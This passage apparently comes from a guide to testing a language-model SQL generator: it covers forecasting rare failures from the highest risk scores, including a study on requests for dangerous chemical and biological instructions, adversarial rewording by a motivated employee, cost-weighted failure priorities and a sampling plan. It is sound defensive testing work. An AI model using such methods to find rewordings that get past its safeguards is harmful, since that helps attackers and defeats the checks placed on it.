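Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of requests that score above $\psi$. Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To forecast the riskiest of $n$ requests, they set $S(\psi)$ to $1/n$, solve for $\psi$ and convert the result back into a probability.

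Suppose that the shop's generator should only read data but occasionally writes a query that deletes rows. The tester measures the first two values below, and a line through them gives the other two:

| Riskiest request among | Probability of a deleting query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 13% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, not on wrong queries. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted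 a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones. Jones and colleagues' method fits its line to ten data points, and a different set of test requests can change that line considerably.

The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones. SAGE's rewrites don't meet this condition, but a random sample from a company's log could. Forecasting would add little for ordinary wrong answers, because some requests already fail nearly every time. It is better suited to rare and serious failures like the deleted rows.

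### Ordinary users, adversaries and costly mistakes

Paul and colleagues distinguish *operational robustness*, which concerns natural variation in use, from *adversarial robustness*, which concerns someone who wants the system to fail. Their own measure, the distance from the original wording to the nearest wording that makes a program go wrong, doesn't fully capture either kind. It also doesn't measure how often users make that change.

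For ordinary users, the failure rate $\theta$ is the right measure, and a failure that nobody runs into can wait. An adversary doesn't follow the operational profile. Suppose that an employee's bonus depends on the number of customers, and the employee rewords the question until the generator counts orders instead. If each attempt has a 3% chance of working, 50 attempts succeed with a probability of

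$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 78\%$$

An exposure rate is more informative here because it also measures what someone can achieve with repeated attempts. It can be too low, since the employee may be more persistent or inventive than the search, or too high, if some of the failures aren't genuine.

When single errors can be very expensive, both frequency and the worst case matter. If $C(t)$ is the cost of a failure on request $t$, the expected cost per request is

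$$\sum_t Q(t)\,p(t)\,C(t)$$

In the example with 51 failures, suppose the common failure costs €10 each time and one of the rare ones leads the shop to place a wrong order worth €1 million. The common failure then costs an average of 5 cents per request and the rare one costs €10, so the rare one should take priority. Frankl and colleagues treat all failures as equally serious, but note that testers can apply the same analysis separately to each level of severity.

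No practical sample is large enough to show that the most serious errors are acceptably rare. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear industry guidelines under which no one could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower risk had to have other safeguards. A company can likewise require a person to check every figure before a large payment, or keep the system from answering certain questions.

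### A testing plan

Since a search finds failures that a sample would miss, and a sample measures a rate that a search can't, a developer needs both:

1. Before release, run an adaptive search and confirm the failures it finds. Include questions that the generator gets wrong in their plain wording, because these may be the most common failures of all.
2. Estimate how often each confirmed failure matters. If the generator sometimes leaves out `DISTINCT`, find the logged requests that count people. If they make up 4% of the log and 25 of 100 reviewed answers are wrong, this failure adds about one percentage point to the failure rate. Fix the failures with the highest expected cost first.
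3. Keep the confirmed failures as regression tests, which the developer reruns after every change to make sure that old failures haven't come back. A system that passes them all may still be unreliable, because the developer has already repaired it for exactly these cases.
4. After each change of model, prompt or schema description, run a fresh search as well. The old tests show only whether the new version repeats the old version's mistakes.
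5. Measure the failure rate on a separate random sample of real requests, with its size fixed in advance. If the developer uses the failures in this sample to improve the system, the new version needs a new sample.
6. Continue sampling after release. With 50 reviewed answers a week, a developer has 300 after six weeks. Complaints can't replace this review, because users often don't notice a wrong number.

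A purely random sample may contain few of the requests where errors are most expensive. The developer can review more of these and then weight the results by how often each type occurs. Suppose that questions about supplier payments are 2% of requests but half of the 300 reviews, and that 15 of those 150 answers are wrong, compared with 3 of the other 150. The unweighted failure rate would be 6%, but the estimate for actual use is

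$$0.02 \cdot \frac{15}{150} + 0.98 \cdot \frac{3}{150} \approx 2.2\%$$

The developer has to update these weights as use changes. If the shop gives its suppliers access to the generator, questions about payments could rise from 2% to 30% of requests. The estimated failure rate would then double to 4.4%, even though the generator had not changed.
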